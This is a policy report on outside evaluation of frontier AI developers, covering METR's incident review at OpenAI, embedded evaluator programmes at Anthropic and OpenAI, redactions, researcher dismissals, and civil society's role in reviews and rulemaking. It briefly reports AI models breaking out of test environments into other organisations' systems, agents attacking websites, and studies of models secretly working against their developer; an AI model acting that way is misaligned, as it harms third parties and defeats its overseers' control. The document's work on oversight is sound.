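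The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits, according to Reuters. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' activity, and OpenAI supplied more complete transcripts only in time for the last visit. A team with one short visit and no right to return would have based its report on incomplete evidence.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that they had worried about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident, and that this worry had affected how they wrote and edited the report.

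In most countries, plane crash investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the records. METR needed an invitation, as it did for its later investigation of Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Apart from the need for an invitation, a review after an event is a good use of an outside assessor, because the question is concrete, the records exist, and the developer can no longer deny that something happened.

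### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. They can follow a model through training instead of testing it for a few days at the end. Amodei wrote on 12 September that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI added a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

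Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. But Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Huo noted that the group encourages other companies to use Anthropic's products. The press releases about Faculty's role did not address the conflict of interest.

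Accenture is far too large to depend on a single partner, but a damaging report by one part of the firm could still cost another part sales. In their open letter on minimum conditions, which had more than 200 signatories by October, the evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. They also called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Faculty does not meet the condition on other business, and Anthropic could have met it by choosing a firm that does not help sell Claude.

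### The dispute over editorial control

Despite the promises of editorial freedom, both companies were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to have the developer's staff watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

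Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

One source said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and that the scheme is meant to narrow the gap between a developer's understanding of its systems and that of outsiders.

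Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

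OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. The developers chose all the assessors in both programmes, but otherwise the arrangements differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
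| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | What the narrow task requires | Anthropic must approve it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential material but not findings it merely dislikes |
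| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | OpenAI redacts confidential information before METR publishes |

Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mostly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests.

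Critics said that none of this amounted to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that the assessors cannot read Slack, where employees message one another, and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to speak to staff. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

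One potentially important term restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also means an employee's account carries little weight unless the company confirms it or records prove it.

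Apollo's pilot will last four months, with a team of six. Its reports will therefore probably not appear before the spring of 2027.

### What redaction leaves

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was an early test of rules on redaction. Anthropic had arranged it separately, before the September pledge. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

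METR could disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

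Both points are fair. A government body could reduce the conflict between them by reading the full version and stating publicly whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute already handles comparable material. Without a second reader, the public has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's, but other experts still can't find a mistake.

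Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, because METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission, while a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

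Korbak wrote that a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In an open letter, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

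OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, said it agreed with the letter that frontier models should be kept open to monitoring, and declined to discuss individual employees in detail.

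By early December no independent finding had settled the matter. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four assessors announced in November. He still called the November terms a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

Whoever is right, the dispute makes an assessor's work harder. Employees can tell an assessor which records to ask for, but few will do so if they think they could be fired for it. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A developer could also tell its employees in writing what they may share with an assessor, and have someone outside the company review any dismissal involving such contact. Those rules would also protect the company, because it could point to the rule an employee had broken.

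### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment from developers for its assessments. Donors pay for most of its work, and their support has grown quickly. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, CNBC reported. In late 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. Donors may pay out a commitment over several years, so the 2024 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, but METR no longer needs a developer's money to survive.

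An outside assessor still needs the developer's cooperation. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR free access to models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety engineer, told Huo that such ties are hard to avoid because anyone with the necessary expertise has probably had contact with the companies.

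METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so even if it grows, it won't have enough evaluators for every developer. Commercial firms could fill the gap, but they need customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor that published an unfavourable report would lose its business. Anthropic itself says that money for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

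Pooled funding would help only if developers gave up the choice of assessor. If Anthropic and OpenAI paid into a common fund but each still picked its own assessor, lenient assessors would continue to get more work. The body that manages the fund should assign the assessors, rotate them and publish the reason whenever it replaces one before the end of a contract. Donations avoid this problem but not every conflict of interest, as donors may have strong views about AI.

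### From invitation to legal duty

Huo reported that when the White House accord appeared, no law required developers to submit to third-party evaluations. The EU's AI Act recommends these evaluations for large developers. The accord does not say how its independent evaluations should work.

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that begin to set up a system for mandatory assessments. One created a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Under the model promoted by the non-profit Fathom, a government licenses private verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks government oversight is essential because evaluators that depend on developers for revenue might otherwise start approving everything.

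The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, would use the same kind of organisation nationally. OpenAI supports that provision, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the California bills. Their support is unsurprising, since licensed private assessors may well be less burdensome for them than a new federal inspectorate, and it makes such laws more likely to pass.

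Ziosi and her co-authors note that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 is one of the measures that would make outside assessment a legal duty instead of leaving it to the developer's invitation.

A registry lists qualified assessors but does not give them access to developers. A law that grants access has to settle the same points that Anthropic and OpenAI have been negotiating in private. It should say which records an assessor can demand, how long the assessment lasts and what the developer may redact, and it should protect employees who answer an assessor's questions. Without such details, a developer could comply by giving assessors four business days with a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, argues that legal mandates should cover how extensive evaluations must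 be, because the companies now have all the bargaining power.

Licensing can also discourage leniency. An assessor that overlooks a serious problem at one developer could lose the right to work for any developer, a penalty no private contract can impose. The effect would depend largely on whether the licensing authority had enough technical staff to recognise a poor assessment.

### Grading companies without their consent

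The Future of Life Institute assesses AI developers without being invited to. Its AI Safety Index grades them from A to F, based on published documents and a voluntary questionnaire. Staff collect evidence on a list of indicators, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, including three Chinese ones. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people.

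The institute chooses the graders, pays for the work and decides what to publish, so a developer cannot delay a result or tone it down. The index also covers companies that would never admit an embedded evaluator, and it lets readers compare them. Its weakness is that the panel has no access to a company's logs, so a company that writes a good policy and ignores it may outscore one that does careful work and publishes little.

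In 2025 the institute organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a developer with a bad grade can easily say the institute opposes its whole business. Having outside experts assign the grades only partly answers this objection, because the institute chooses both the experts and the indicators.

The index could add indicators for embedded evaluation. Developers and their assessors have published many of the terms of these evaluations, so the panel could grade each company on how many days its assessors get, whether they can interview staff in private and how much the company redacts. A company could improve its grade on these indicators only by giving outsiders better access.

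## How civil society takes part in reviews

The Future of Life Institute can grade a company that doesn't cooperate, but it can't make the company answer questions. Civil society groups have a better chance of getting answers through a peer review, because examiners can take up their evidence and ask the reviewed party to respond. How much this helps depends on when the groups join the review and who decides whether to admit them.

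### Points of entry at each stage

Civil society groups can first take part when the scope of a review is being decided. Examiners are unlikely to read much evidence on subjects they aren't studying, so it helps to influence the questions. Few processes formally allow this. In the Universal Periodic Review, only governments ask questions, so civil society groups lobby diplomats. UPR Info, a non-profit in Geneva, organised three series of meetings in 2025 where these groups could brief governments before a review. In aid reviews, the review team and the donor agree on the areas of focus between themselves. A secretariat for AI reviews could publish its proposed areas and invite comments for two weeks before settling them. A trade union might ask whether staff can report a safety problem without losing their jobs, a question that examiners from other companies might prefer not to raise.

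Groups can then submit shadow reports alongside the official self-report. These groups rarely see internal documents, but they can check a company's promises against public facts. For example, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, which summarises a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt work on the most powerful systems, argued that this broke the Seoul commitments, and 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter that August. Google, which had called the March version experimental, said it was keeping its commitments. Nobody had the job of deciding who was right. Examiners could have established most of the facts quickly by asking Google for the dated test results.

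*Universal Periodic Review* (2022), a guide for civil society groups, advises them to provide first-hand information, make proposals specific enough to measure, and report what the government has done about earlier recommendations. In AI, the most useful shadow reports would often show examiners where to look. If a developer's framework requires a test that its published results don't mention, the group should name the test and the model so that the examiners can request the file.

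During a visit, examiners can question these groups in person, as aid reviewers do at a donor's headquarters. A team reviewing an AI developer should hold these meetings away from the company's offices and choose the guests itself. It should look for people who have dealt with the company, such as a researcher who reported a flaw or the operator of a website that the company's agents attacked, because they can describe how long the company took to reply and whether it fixed the problem. The team would probably learn little from a campaigner who has only read the published policies.

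Outsiders seldom see the draft report. The reviewed party sees it so that it can correct mistakes, but has little reason to point out mistakes in its own favour. A group whose evidence appears in the draft should be able to check the passages that rely on it. Examiners can send the group only those passages, to protect confidential material elsewhere in the report.

Civil society groups usually have very little time to speak at the plenary. The UN Human Rights Council adopts the outcome of a Universal Periodic Review about six months after the review session, and accredited groups may speak for 90 seconds each. An older UN handbook, *A Practical Guide for Civil Society*, describes a shared segment of 20 minutes, enough for 13 speakers. The government has normally decided which recommendations to accept before the plenary. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) proposes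 that governments use the plenary to explain how and when they will carry out the recommendations they have accepted, so that groups have something new to respond to. CIVICUS Lens' *System under strain* reported that the UN has begun to shorten Council sessions to save money, which gives civil society fewer chances to speak.

Groups can send the UN a mid-term report of any length on what the government has done since the review, preferably after about two years. Local groups may still be following the issue every week by then, after the foreign diplomats have moved on to other countries. Two years would be too long to wait for a review of an AI developer, so groups could instead track accepted recommendations monthly, if the developer publishes a list of them with deadlines.

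### Three ways to include outsiders

The Universal Periodic Review officially includes civil society submissions in its documents. In the review under the UN Convention against Corruption, the government being reviewed largely decides civil society's role. More than 50 countries belong to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and promise to publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay their governments. Civil society has seats on the groups that run the EITI. The EITI is a multi-stakeholder assessment rather than a peer review, because its own secretariat checks each country's work and an international board decides the result.

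| Stage | Universal Periodic Review | UN anti-corruption review | EITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions | Groups lobby the governments that ask them | A standard checklist sets most of them | Civil society members help to plan the country's work |
| Giving evidence | UN staff summarise groups' submissions | Groups contribute if the government consults them | Groups send their views to the secretariat |
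| Seeing the draft | No formal role | No formal role | Civil society members of the national group can comment |
| Deciding the outcome | Accredited groups make short statements | Groups have no seat in the states' meeting | Civil society has seats on the board |

UN staff have to be extremely selective when they summarise submissions for the Universal Periodic Review. A group may submit up to 2,815 words alone, or 5,630 as part of a coalition, and the staff reduce everything they receive on a country to ten pages, according to *A Practical Guide to the UPR*. UPR Info (2026) puts the number of submissions for China's 2024 review at 162. If each had been an individual report of the maximum length, they would have totalled about 456,000 words, and a ten-page summary of roughly 5,000 words would have had room for about one word in 90. The staff tend to favour well-known groups, neutral language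 and submissions that many organisations support. This is a reasonable way to handle far too much text, but a small group with new information can easily be left out.

The main advantage of this procedure is that the reviewed government can't exclude a submission. The UN also posts the original submissions online, so diplomats can read more than the summary.

Governments can still refuse to be reviewed, as the United States did when it did not attend its session in November 2025. UPR Info opposes holding a review without the state concerned, because the review is meant to be a dialogue. But it argues that civil society groups should still be able to submit reports, so that a government cannot avoid scrutiny by not attending. The same approach would suit AI reviews, where the secretariat could publish the outside evidence even if a developer withdrew.

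The anti-corruption review gives the reviewed government much more control. According to Bao and Hall's *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*, one camp in the negotiations argued for a "controlled review" without country visits, published reports or civil society participation. Another camp considered all of these necessary for collecting and analysing information. In Doha in 2009, states compromised on rules that encourage governments to consult outsiders on the self-report and to let examiners meet these outsiders during a visit, but require neither. Most visits have included such a meeting. The UN publishes only a summary of the findings unless the government releases the full report. Civil society groups have no official channel for shadow reports, so a network called the UNCAC Coalition publishes them itself.

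These rules work well for governments that are willing to hear criticism, but they also allow a government with something to hide to exclude its critics. Examiners may therefore hear least from civil society in the countries where they most need its input.

The EITI makes this kind of exclusion much harder. Officials, companies and civil society organisations sit together in each country's national group, and civil society chooses its own members. The international board also considers whether independent groups can work freely. In March 2017 it suspended Azerbaijan because of restrictions on civil society, and Azerbaijan left the EITI the next day. The board had shown that it would enforce the rule against a major oil producer, but Azerbaijani groups lost their formal role in monitoring the country's oil money when it left.

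AI developers could leave a voluntary review just as quickly, which is a reason to begin with something like the UN's open submissions. A company would find these easier to accept than civil society members with votes. But the risk of developers leaving doesn't justify copying the anti-corruption rules, which would let a developer choose which of its critics the examiners meet.

### Whether submissions reach the recommendations

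The largest study of whether governments take up civil society proposals suggests that many are taken up, at least in a diluted form. *The Universal Periodic Review* (McMahon, 2013) compared 2,448 proposals from the UN's summaries for reviews between December 2008 and May 2012 with the recommendations that governments went on to make. It found a corresponding recommendation for 67% of them. The match was close for 27% of all the proposals, and for another 40% governments had recommended something more general on the same subject.

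Amnesty International proposed that Bahrain allow demonstrations for election purposes, and Japan recommended that Bahrain take the measures needed to guarantee freedom of expression, association and assembly. The study counts this as a general match, but Bahrain could claim progress on Japan's recommendation without allowing election demonstrations. Human Rights Watch wanted Kazakhstan to cap the damages that courts award for defamation, and the Netherlands recommended that Kazakhstan revise its libel law to limit such awards. That recommendation kept nearly all of the original proposal, and anyone can check whether the law has changed.

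Neither figure proves that civil society influenced the result, as McMahon acknowledges. A government may have planned to raise a subject before any group mentioned it, particularly when the problem was well known. The study also started from the UN's summaries, so it offers little evidence about proposals that UN staff left out. On the other hand, it could not measure what groups achieved by speaking to diplomats directly.

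Reviewed governments accepted about 80% of the recommendations that reflected civil society proposals, compared with 74% of all recommendations. An earlier study by Lawrence Moss found the opposite among 16 states reviewed in 2008, which accepted 38% of the recommendations that matched civil society concerns and 57% of the rest. Moss's sample was much smaller and came from the beginning of the process, so the later figures probably deserve more weight. But if recommending governments make proposals vaguer before putting them forward, a high acceptance rate may partly reflect how little the recommendations require.

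Acceptance rates also differed greatly by subject. Governments accepted 94% of the matching recommendations on disability but only 66% of those on freedom of expression. In AI, a government would probably be more willing to publish guidance for schools than to give its safety institute the power to delay a release.

A group seems more likely to influence recommendations if it works with others. *Unpacking the Relationship between State and NGO Recommendations in the UPR Process* (Etone and Vasilliades, 2025) found that, in Kenya and Zambia, governments' recommendations aligned with those of local groups, to a degree that depended on the groups' lobbying and on whether the country had a well-organised national coalition. APC, a digital rights network, claims that its own submissions had a "discernible impact" on recommendations, although an organisation's account of its own influence is weak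 evidence.

An AI review could produce much better evidence of civil society's influence with little extra work. The secretariat could number every proposal it receives and record whether the examiners adopted it, changed it or left it out. Researchers would no longer have to guess at that influence from similar wording in the proposals and the final report, and groups would learn which kinds of submission are worth writing.

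### What three NGOs found missing

Civil society groups that are admitted to a review may still not be able to speak freely. Each government that adheres to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must run an office, called a National Contact Point, that handles complaints against companies. These offices review one another. Accountability Counsel, ICAR and OECD Watch's *Advancing and Strengthening the OECD National Contact Point Peer Review Process* (2018) draws on interviews about the reviews of the Belgian, Danish, Italian, Swiss and Chilean offices. The 27 interviewees had taken part in such reviews or worked on them, and included officials, business representatives and campaigners.

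Most found the reviews worthwhile, and one office had used its review to push for more support from its own government. But outside groups had to return their questionnaires to the office under review, often without knowing how it would pass them on. Its officials could also sit in on the examiners' meetings with those groups. Some interviewees saw no harm in this, but others feared that criticism would damage their relationship with an office they still needed, or even lead to reprisals. The examiners had also sometimes met a company and the people complaining about it together, which made it hard for either side to be frank. The OECD had changed this practice by the time the NGOs published their critique.

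The final report often left out what the groups said. In the Swiss case, civil society groups knew about the office but thought it lacked independence and effectiveness. The review instead presented their lack of awareness of the office as a main problem. A publicity campaign might raise awareness, but it would not make the office more independent or effective. The examiners did not explain why they had preferred their own account.

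Many recommendations were also too weak to require action. Examiners told the Belgian office to "consider" including representatives of non-governmental organisations. The office followed this recommendation by considering the idea, but decided to hold an annual meeting with them instead. Offices generally acted on easier matters, such as promoting the guidelines at conferences, before they changed their structure or their handling of complaints. They did not have to publish the follow-up reports they sent to the OECD a year later, although three had done so.

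Accountability Counsel, ICAR and OECD Watch wanted the secretariat to collect the questionnaires and the reviewed office to stay out of the meetings. They also asked that reports include every stakeholder recommendation or explain why the examiners had left it out. These NGOs campaign for stronger complaint offices, so they are hardly neutral, and the OECD may since have corrected the faults in the early reviews they studied. But their procedural criticisms don't depend on how good the complaint offices are. Anyone designing an AI review should adopt the first two changes. The third would be impractical with 162 submissions, but examiners could group similar proposals and answer each group once.

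### AI summits and the United Nations

Governments have not yet reviewed one another's oversight of frontier AI, so the best guide to how they might treat civil society in such reviews is how they have treated it at AI summits. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, included only a few civil society participants. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the people AI would affect most had been left out.

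Later summit hosts gave civil society more access, but usually not to the meetings where governments made decisions. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the formats used in Paris and Delhi. The 2025 Paris summit had a steering committee and working groups with members from several sectors, but their influence varied and access to the main summit was restricted. The 2026 Delhi summit put civil society sessions on the official programme and admitted the general public, and one side event drew more than 400 people. But civil society groups were not allowed in on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present.

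Hickok and colleagues organised that side event and would like more influence for groups like theirs. Their most useful point is that the summits have no permanent secretariat, no standard method for combining what outsiders submit and no system for checking whether governments keep their promises. Each host sets new rules, which civil society groups have to learn at short notice. A peer review with a permanent secretariat would solve much of this problem.

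The United Nations offers more continuity, but its members disagree about how much say outsiders should have. In 2025 they negotiated the rules for a scientific panel on AI and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One draft provided for an independent committee to help select the panel and opened the whole dialogue to all groups. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the digital rights organisation GPD, reports that the next draft gave states more control over appointments and confined other groups to one plenary segment, which it calls a clear regression. The G77, a large bloc of developing countries, and China also could not support that draft. They wanted priority for member states and more help for developing countries with their own AI policies.

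The dispute was about influence as well as openness. Many developing countries have little influence over AI companies, and a UN meeting is one of the few places where they have as much say as the United States. They may reasonably worry about sharing that forum with civil society organisations based mostly in richer countries. The General Assembly settled the rules in August 2025 and kept the power to appoint the panel's 40 members. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call for candidates.

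The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which here means helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure they need for AI. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

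Such a ranking reflects who chose to reply and doesn't measure public opinion in any country. It also doesn't mean that governments are indifferent to safety, since an official who cannot hire anyone able to test a model may see building capacity as the first step towards safety. Still, the ranking is a good reason to let outsiders comment on the scope of a peer review. If governments alone chose the questions, examiners might spend most of their time on training programmes and little on whether anyone acts on a dangerous test result.

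The effect of the submissions is harder to judge. The meeting held plenaries on four themes, followed by one for all stakeholders. Some experts at a later event thought the meeting had stayed abstract and high-level. Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Any group that wants to know what became of its submission will have to ask before then.

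### Who counts as civil society

If a review reserves a role for civil society, its organisers have to decide who qualifies. The usual definition excludes governments and businesses but still covers very different organisations. For the Bletchley summit, the British government listed academia and civil society under one heading, which included universities, think tanks, rights organisations and groups that work on catastrophic risks. These groups often disagree. A rights organisation may want examiners to study how police forces use facial recognition, while a safety campaign may consider any risk short of human extinction a distraction. If a panel has only one civil society seat, whoever fills it will represent some of these groups badly.

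Trade unions have a stronger claim than most groups to speak for other people, because their members elect their leaders. But they also bargain with employers and may favour rules that protect their members' jobs. The OECD deals with this by recognising separate bodies for unions, business and civil society groups, each of which presents its own views. An AI review could do the same, so that a union would not have to compete with a digital rights group for a place.

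An organisation's legal form is a poor test of its independence. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit, but examiners should treat its evidence as coming from the industry. Less obvious cases include a research centre partly funded by a developer and an evaluation group, such as METR, that relies on developers for access. These organisations may do excellent work, but they should disclose the connection in their submissions.

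Some governments also set up or support groups that pretend to be independent. McMahon notes that such groups can fill a review with praise and mild recommendations. He mentions anecdotal evidence that they were active in the reviews of China, Venezuela and Cuba, but no reliable list of them exists and people disagree about how to define them. An AI developer could do something similar by funding a users' association that praises its products.

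Letting governments decide which groups are genuine creates a different problem, because they can hold up their critics. Only groups with UN accreditation may speak when the Human Rights Council adopts a review, and a committee of 19 states handles applications. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years while India kept sending it questions, and obtained accreditation in 2022. A developer that could vet its own critics would probably delay them too.

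Much of this difficulty disappears if a review treats evidence and votes separately. If a shadow report contains a document proving that a developer skipped a test, it doesn't matter how many people its authors represent. Examiners can accept evidence from anyone and check it. Seats on a governing body require stricter rules, because their holders use judgement on behalf of others. The EITI lets each constituency choose its own representatives, which seems the best available solution. These representatives should also disclose their funding and links to governments and developers.

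### Reasons to keep outsiders out

The most serious argument for limiting access is security, since every extra reader of a sensitive file makes a leak more likely. This justifies keeping most outsiders away from the files, but not refusing their evidence, because a shadow report gives the review information without exposing any of its files. Where civil society has a seat on the governing body, its representatives could read sensitive findings under the same rules as the examiners, much as human rights groups do on the Global Network Initiative's board.

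Officials and engineers may also be less candid with critics in the room. Nuclear operators make a similar argument for keeping their reviews confidential. Examiners can meet this concern by questioning the reviewed party in private. The National Contact Point reviews suggest that outside groups should have private meetings too, since they were uneasy about criticising an office while its officials listened. Examiners can compare the two accounts afterwards. But outsiders can't challenge false statements they don't hear, so examiners should put the main disputed facts to each side before writing the report.

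Consultation also takes time, and AI reviews would have to be quick. Waiting three months for submissions could make a finding about a particular model useless. To avoid this delay, the secretariat could accept evidence all year and file it under the commitment it concerns, so that examiners would have it on their first day. It could then open a final two-week window for anything new. Small groups would still struggle with that deadline, especially if they have to work in a foreign language, but they could send most of their evidence earlier. If an urgent review followed a serious incident, the examiners could publish the facts they had established and add outside evidence in a second edition a month or two later.

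## Whether money skews consultation

A two-week deadline is inconvenient for a company with a policy department, but it may exclude a charity with one employee. This unequal participation doesn't prove that the company has more influence, because officials may read 50 letters from companies and follow the one from the charity. To show unequal influence, a researcher has to compare what each side asked for with what changed in the final text, and consider whether officials would have made those changes anyway.

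Money could affect what a reviewer or government hears in six ways:

- more submissions
- more staff time to follow drafts and attend meetings
- technical and legal expertise
- private meetings with officials
- grants to groups that appear to be independent
- a say in which questions officials ask, before the public consultation opens

Much of the evidence on influence comes from the United States, where federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and then issue a final text. Researchers can then compare the comments with the changes to the rule. These studies are about regulation rather than peer review, but an examiner reading submissions has a similar job to an agency reading comments.

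### Who changes American rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the business share of the comments rose, so the number of comments may matter as well as their arguments. But businesses choose which rules to comment on, and they may comment most often when they have a strong case or know that an agency is undecided. Either tendency would make their comments look more influential than they were.

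*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found a similar pattern. It examined over 260,000 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis and identified more than 6,000 organisations that had lobbied on them. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more likely to get the changes they wanted. These advantages multiply, so if rich organisations were twice as likely to comment as poor ones, and each comment were twice as likely to succeed, they would win four times as many changes per organisation.

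The study doesn't show that agencies defer to wealth itself. Rich organisations can hire people who write better comments, and an official who follows the better argument is doing the job properly. The public still loses if a poorer group had an equally good argument but nobody to write it up.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* describes a study that used language models to read more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The views of well-resourced commenters tended to appear in the final rules and also in the proposals, which the SEC writes before the public can comment. Comparing texts can't show whether these organisations reached officials early or the SEC already agreed with them.

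### Detail and private meetings

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a clearer example of how expertise turns into influence. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade*. Regulated companies wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Groups representing the people the rules were meant to protect filed only a few general comments.

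Detail mattered partly because a judge may strike down a rule if the agency has ignored a specific objection, so officials had to answer the companies at length but could deal with a general letter quickly. The companies also had information that the EPA needed, such as what a filter costs. AI developers have the same advantage, since only the developer may know how long a test takes or why an engineer switched off a safeguard. Examiners need this information, but they can ask for the records behind it.

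Private meetings are harder to study because many leave no record. However, there are records of outside groups' meetings with OIRA, the White House office that reviews important American rules before agencies publish them. Haeder and Yackee compared these records with changes to the rules. According to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, rules that drew more lobbying changed more, and the process tended to favour businesses, which typically wanted weaker rules. Lobbyists may also request more meetings when they expect a rule to change, so the meetings probably explain only part of the pattern.

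### Grants to apparently independent groups

An official is more likely to believe a company if a charity makes the same point. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) tested whether companies take advantage of this. They matched grants from American corporate foundations with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016.

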